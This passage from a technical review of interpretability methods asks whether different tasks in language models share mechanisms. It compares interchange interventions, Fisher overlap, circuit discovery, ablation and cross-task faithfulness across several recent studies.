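In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this test to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes before the verb. For each of seven such constructions, they learned a single direction in language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, then tested it on the other six.

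The directions transferred to other constructions. In sentences with one clause, their effect on those constructions was significantly larger than on two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used the same possible continuations without the displaced phrase, which makes it unlikely that the directions merely promoted certain words. Transfer was stronger when both sentences involved people or both involved things, and weaker from simple sentences to those with an embedded clause. The models therefore seem to process different constructions partly in the same way, rather than by one rule that applies everywhere.

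*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to fifteen languages and four models. Directions learned in one language influenced the same kind of grammar in others much more than the controls did, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The effect largely persisted when new words replaced the original answers, which suggests that the matching sentences had not simply produced directions that link translated words.

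Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They learned a subspace that controls which colour the model reports. A subspace trained on any one of four categories (beliefs, fiction, the past or hypothetical situations) also controlled the model's answers in the other three. Scores on their transfer index ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across the three model families, well above the scores for random subspaces.

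They also found that a model can use the same fact in separate ways. When a rule linked an object's colour to a further conclusion, one subspace controlled the conclusion and a different one controlled the reported colour. Changing the first altered the conclusion without a matching change in the reported colour. A similarity score for the whole layer couldn't be used to detect this, because both uses draw on the same activations.

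Steele and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm. They limit the search to linear subspaces and compare the result with random subspaces. Transfer to another task is a further safeguard, since a subspace that only fits the quirks of its training examples is unlikely to work there.

Transfer between tasks can fail even when the task is easy to identify from the activations. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a simple classifier used a model's activations to identify which task its worked examples illustrated with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at one position never made the model switch tasks. Replacing them at every example answer worked up to 96% of the time, but only 7 of 56 task pairs reached 50%. The successful pairs had similar output formats, so they may share little more than the form of the answer.

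A failed transfer can also mean that two tasks store similar information along different directions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) moved parts of activations between subject areas. The parts that reflect a combination of three inputs didn't transfer consistently, but aligning the subspaces improved transfer on held-out examples.

In the OR/AND unit, swapping the component along (1, 1) replaces the number of inputs that are on and has the predicted effect in both contexts, so the test detects the shared summation step. But it would also succeed if the inputs meant different things in the two contexts, so it can't distinguish a shared concept from a general-purpose adder. With two copies of the OR unit, swapping a subspace learned in one copy has no effect on the task that uses the other, even though both copies run the same algorithm.

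Unlike CKA and the Fisher, interchange interventions provide evidence that a specific part of the activations controls the output in both tasks. They can also reveal asymmetries between tasks. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald found that directions learned on common constructions tended to work on rare ones more than the other way round, perhaps because rare constructions rely on processing that the model learned from common ones. Fisher overlap and Fisher alignment are symmetric, so they would miss this difference.

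## Comparison with circuits and ablation

A circuit is the set of network parts that produce a behaviour, and researchers check it by switching parts off. This seems much closer to a mechanism than a sensitivity score does, so one could treat circuits as the standard and check whether the Fisher overlap between two tasks agrees with the overlap between their circuits. None of the circuit studies discussed below reports Fisher overlap for the same tasks, so they can't show how often the two measures agree, but they do show how reliable circuit overlap is as a standard.

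### How researchers find and test a circuit

The first step is to draw the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, plus the input and the output. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a small subset of these edges, usually no more than 5%.

Researchers use activation patching to find the important components. They pair a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They run the model on the clean input but give one component the activation it had on the corrupted input, and measure how far the preference for "are" over "is" falls. This is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but used to locate important components rather than to test what they represent.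 Each component needs its own run, and patching edges one by one takes far more runs, since even the small language model GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. For the edge from component u to component v,

estimated effect = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥm

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, m is the score of interest (such as the probability of "are" minus that of "is"), and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of m with respect to v's input. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

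EAP is therefore a gradient method, and like the Fisher, it uses a backpropagated error. The gradient for a weight matrix W is eaᵀ, where e is the backpropagated error and a is the incoming activation. EAP estimates the effect of patching that activation as eᵀW(a′ − a), where e is now the gradient of m. Some agreement between Fisher overlap and the overlap of EAP circuits would come from this shared term and wouldn't count as independent confirmation.

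The other components of the Fisher and EAP scores differ, and most of the differences favor EAP. For example, the OR unit with an irrelevant third input had its largest Fisher entry on that input's weight, even though the weight was zero. EAP scores this connection zero because its estimate includes the weight.

Saturation affects both methods. With a gain of 20 and only the first input on, the OR gate gives answer 1 with probability 0.99995. Patching the first input to zero lowers the probability to 0.00005, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 0.0009. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and with enough points it recovers the full drop. It still misses backups, such as b in the network that outputs the larger of a = 1.0x and b = 0.9x, because the gradient for b is zero at every point between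 the two inputs.

Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges and test whether they are enough on their own:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

In this formula, m is the full model's score on the clean input, m_∅ is its score when every edge carries corrupted activations, and m_C is its score when only the circuit's edges carry clean ones. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole behaviour, and 0 means it contributes nothing. The converse test is to ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears.

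Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activations with those from a corrupted input, with average activations, or with zeros. Zeros are the crudest choice because real activations are rarely zero. Later layers then receive inputs that did not occur in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the component's importance.

Unlike the Fisher, ablation tests measure the effect of changing the network by a realistic amount. But they evaluate one circuit at a time, so two circuits can each pass while the overlap between them remains hard to interpret.

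### The method matters more than the task

A standard of comparison should give similar answers when two reasonable methods measure the same thing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits do this on six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, two that require finding a name or colour in the prompt, and two sets of science questions. They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps total importance constant from layer to layer. They kept the top-scoring tenth of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples.

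The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, this corresponds to sharing 37% of their parts across methods and 72% across tasks. A researcher who checked Fisher overlap against one method's circuits could easily reach a different conclusion with the other's.

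Li and Subramani also ablated each circuit and measured the damage to every task. They repeated the whole exercise with individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks instead of whole components:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
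| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of components, ablating another task's circuit reduces performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. The circuits consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks, even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start-of-text token.

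Neurons show the opposite pattern. The circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, and ablation damage is far more specific. But the neurons involved vary between examples of the same task, so the circuit describes only a small part of what happens on any one input. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

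Two tasks were exceptions to these averages. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name-finding task left accuracy on that task unchanged. For addition, removing the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's took away 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component-level circuit can therefore contain specialised components even when it shares most of its components with other tasks, and a high Jaccard index would not show this.

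Fisher overlap depends on the level of detail in the same way. Summing the normalised diagonal entries within each component before comparing two tasks can raise the overlap but never lower it. For example, two tasks that rely on different halves of every component's weights have an overlap of 0 when compared weight by weight, but can have an overlap of 1 when compared component by component.

Earlier circuit studies took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani note that the circuits for one pair of tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common. Without unrelated tasks for comparison, this overlap could reflect either an algorithm that the two tasks share or components that every task needs.

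### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit found for one task performs another when everything else is ablated. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* measured both this and overlap, and the two measures gave different results. The study was motivated by a neuroscience finding that certain regions of the human brain respond to language in general but not to mathematics or reasoning. It tested whether language models likewise separate "formal" skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject, from "functional" ones, such as recalling a capital city or continuing a sentence with a later year.

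They chose five tasks of each kind and five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task and model, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Median score | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the edges | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

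The models show almost no division between formal and functional tasks when measured by circuit overlap. When the researchers grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap, the task about years was grouped with the grammatical ones. Grouping by cross-task faithfulness instead put all five formal tasks together and kept the functional ones apart. The division was clearer still for circuits made of whole components rather than edges.

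The researchers regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure because it reflects how much each part matters, whereas the Jaccard index counts marginal and crucial edges equally. Still, the median score is only 0.11, which means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another. That supports some similarity among the formal tasks, perhaps because each uses a different selection from a shared pool of parts, but the scores are far too low to support a single grammar mechanism.

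Two tasks can also have a low cross-task score when they share much of their mechanism. Suppose each task takes ten steps in sequence, and the first nine are the same. Each circuit lacks the other task's last step, so it cannot perform the other task at all. The cross-task faithfulness is 0, even though the Jaccard index of the steps is 0.82 and the nine common steps are most of what there is to understand about how the network performs either task.

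### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. Each prompt contained a short sequence of unrelated words, some distractors, and the sequence again, and the model had to supply the word that came next the first time. The study extracted circuits with ACDC, a method that removes edges one after another as long as the output hardly changes. This produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, covering four frequency bands and a mixed condition.

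In the largest model, circuits for different conditions had a Jaccard index of only 0.37, which could mean that the model uses separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the edges shared by all five conditions and adding those found for only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition where they were found and by 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, 81–97% of the benefit carried over to the other conditions.

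Swapping activations led to the same conclusion. In every model except the smallest, moving the internal state from a sentence in one frequency band to a sentence in another made the model give the first sentence's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as swaps within a band did. Most of the difference between the circuits also appeared within a single band. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same band with fresh examples had an index of only 0.39.

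A test that always finds transfer would be worthless, so the researchers built a case where it should fail. They trained small transformers on prompts whose first symbol told the model either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation beforehand that copying relied on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. They then ran the same procedure as before:

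| | Common and rare words, largest model | Copying and recall, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, same condition extracted twice | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index, different conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Benefit that carries over between conditions | 97% | −6% |

Transfer decisively separates the case with one computation from the case with two. The raw overlap between conditions separates them much less clearly, at 0.37 for one computation and 0.21 for two. These scores are more useful when compared with the overlap between repeated extractions, because 0.37 is nearly that high and 0.21 is far below it. Even then, a low score establishes only that the parts differ. The algorithm may still be the same, as it was in the two copies of the OR unit.

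Their results also suggest that cross-task faithfulness can be misleading. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this practice raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. The extra edges may therefore make one task's circuit appear to perform another task that its own edges can't perform.

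### One task, many circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. They mainly tested GPT-2 on naming the person who receives something, as in completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Their search learns which edges to keep so that the circuit performs the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

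The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got every example right. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04), only about twice the 46 expected by chance. Results on eight other benchmarks were similar, with indices between 0.05 and 0.11 and accuracies above 91%. In 20 runs of the search on the naming task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

This is a serious problem for comparisons between tasks. If a task can have a circuit overlap of 0.04 with itself, then the same overlap between two tasks gives almost no evidence about whether the network treats them differently.

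Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Their ablation results make that doubtful. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 shared edges, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off, which never happens in normal use. In both cases, the second circuit is not an independent way of doing the task.

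The number of circuits also depends on how strict the test is, and choosing between two names is an easy test. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest Jaccard index between runs on the naming task was 0.34. With a test that covered only the task itself, the lowest index was 0.06.

The smallest circuit found has three edges, which lead from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output. On its own, this circuit gets 86.7% of the examples right. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore have made all three seem unimportant.

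In large networks, such variety could be an accident of the search. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out for small networks by checking every candidate within the limits they set. As they widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of valid circuit explanations for a logic gate rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour. When so many circuits are valid, the overlap between two tasks depends heavily on which ones the search returns.

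### Shared components and forgetting

Circuit overlap does have one practical success, which Fisher overlap shares. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. They used EAP to find the 400 most important edges for each dataset and listed the components that these edges connect. For 24 pairings of different tasks, such as sentiment and translation, they measured how much training on the first task reduced performance on the second.

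Training did more damage when the two tasks had more components in common. However, the 24 pairings come from only six datasets, so a single easily damaged task that happens to rely on components that many tasks use could account for much of the pattern.

To test whether the shared components were responsible, Li and colleagues froze them and trained only the remaining weights on the first task. The model then kept some of the second-task performance that it had lost under ordinary training. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it intervenes on the suspected cause. But freezing any components limits how much the model can change, so measuring how much of the benefit comes from sharing requires a comparison with freezing equally many components that the tasks don't share. The remaining loss is unsurprising because training could still change the components that only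 the second task used and the earlier layers that feed the frozen ones.

If anything, these results count against the idea that the shared components served the same function in both tasks. Improving a function that both tasks need should sometimes help both, but overlap brought no gains between unlike tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that training adapts the shared components to the first task in ways that don't suit the second. Components that do unrelated things for the two tasks would be prone to this.

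### Which tests say more

Overlap between tasks is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, whether one counts weights, neurons, edges or whole components. General-purpose parts increase the overlap, while duplicated or interchangeable parts reduce it, and the choice of method can do either. Tests of what the shared parts do provide considerably stronger evidence, though some are more informative than others.

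Selective ablation is the least demanding of these tests. It removes the shared parts and checks that performance drops on both tasks but not on unrelated ones. The check on unrelated tasks is essential, as the component circuits of Li and Subramani show. Ablation should also cover combinations of parts, or it will miss cases like the three edges in GPT-2. A clear result shows that both tasks depend on the same specialised parts, but not that they depend on them for the same reason.

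Cross-task faithfulness ranks higher because the parts found for one task must be sufficient to perform the other, not just necessary. A circuit is unlikely to succeed by accident if it is small, the researchers keep only its own edges, and it fails on unrelated tasks. Failure is less informative because a single missing step can cause it.

Causal swapping is the most informative test because it tests what information the parts carry. In a version of the sum-and-difference network with output y = 3h₁ + h₂, suppose h₁ and h₂ are both 1 or both −1 in task A and always have opposite signs in task B. Both tasks use the same two edges. Deleting either edge changes both outputs, and each task's circuit performs the other task perfectly, so ablation and cross-task faithfulness don't distinguish the two tasks. Swapping the part of the activations that lies along (1, 1), the only direction in which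 task A's inputs vary, changes task A's output exactly as it should but has no effect on task B, whose inputs never vary in that direction.

Swapping can also mislead in the same network. The direction (3, 1) gives perfect results on task A and transfers perfectly to task B. However, it is the direction of the output weights, so it would transfer between any two tasks that use those weights. Méloux and colleagues found a larger case by enumeration, in which incompatible algorithms all achieved perfect scores on interchange interventions. A successful transfer therefore needs the same kind of control as ablation: an unrelated task with the same possible answers, on which the swap should fail.

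With that control in place, swapping can also show that two separate mechanisms represent the same quantity in the same way, which the other tests can't. In the network with two copies of the OR unit, the copies have no weights in common. Ablating one copy leaves the other task intact, and neither copy's circuit performs the other's task. But if we put the weighted sum from the first copy into the second, the second copy gives the answer for the first copy's input, because both copies represent that sum in the same way.
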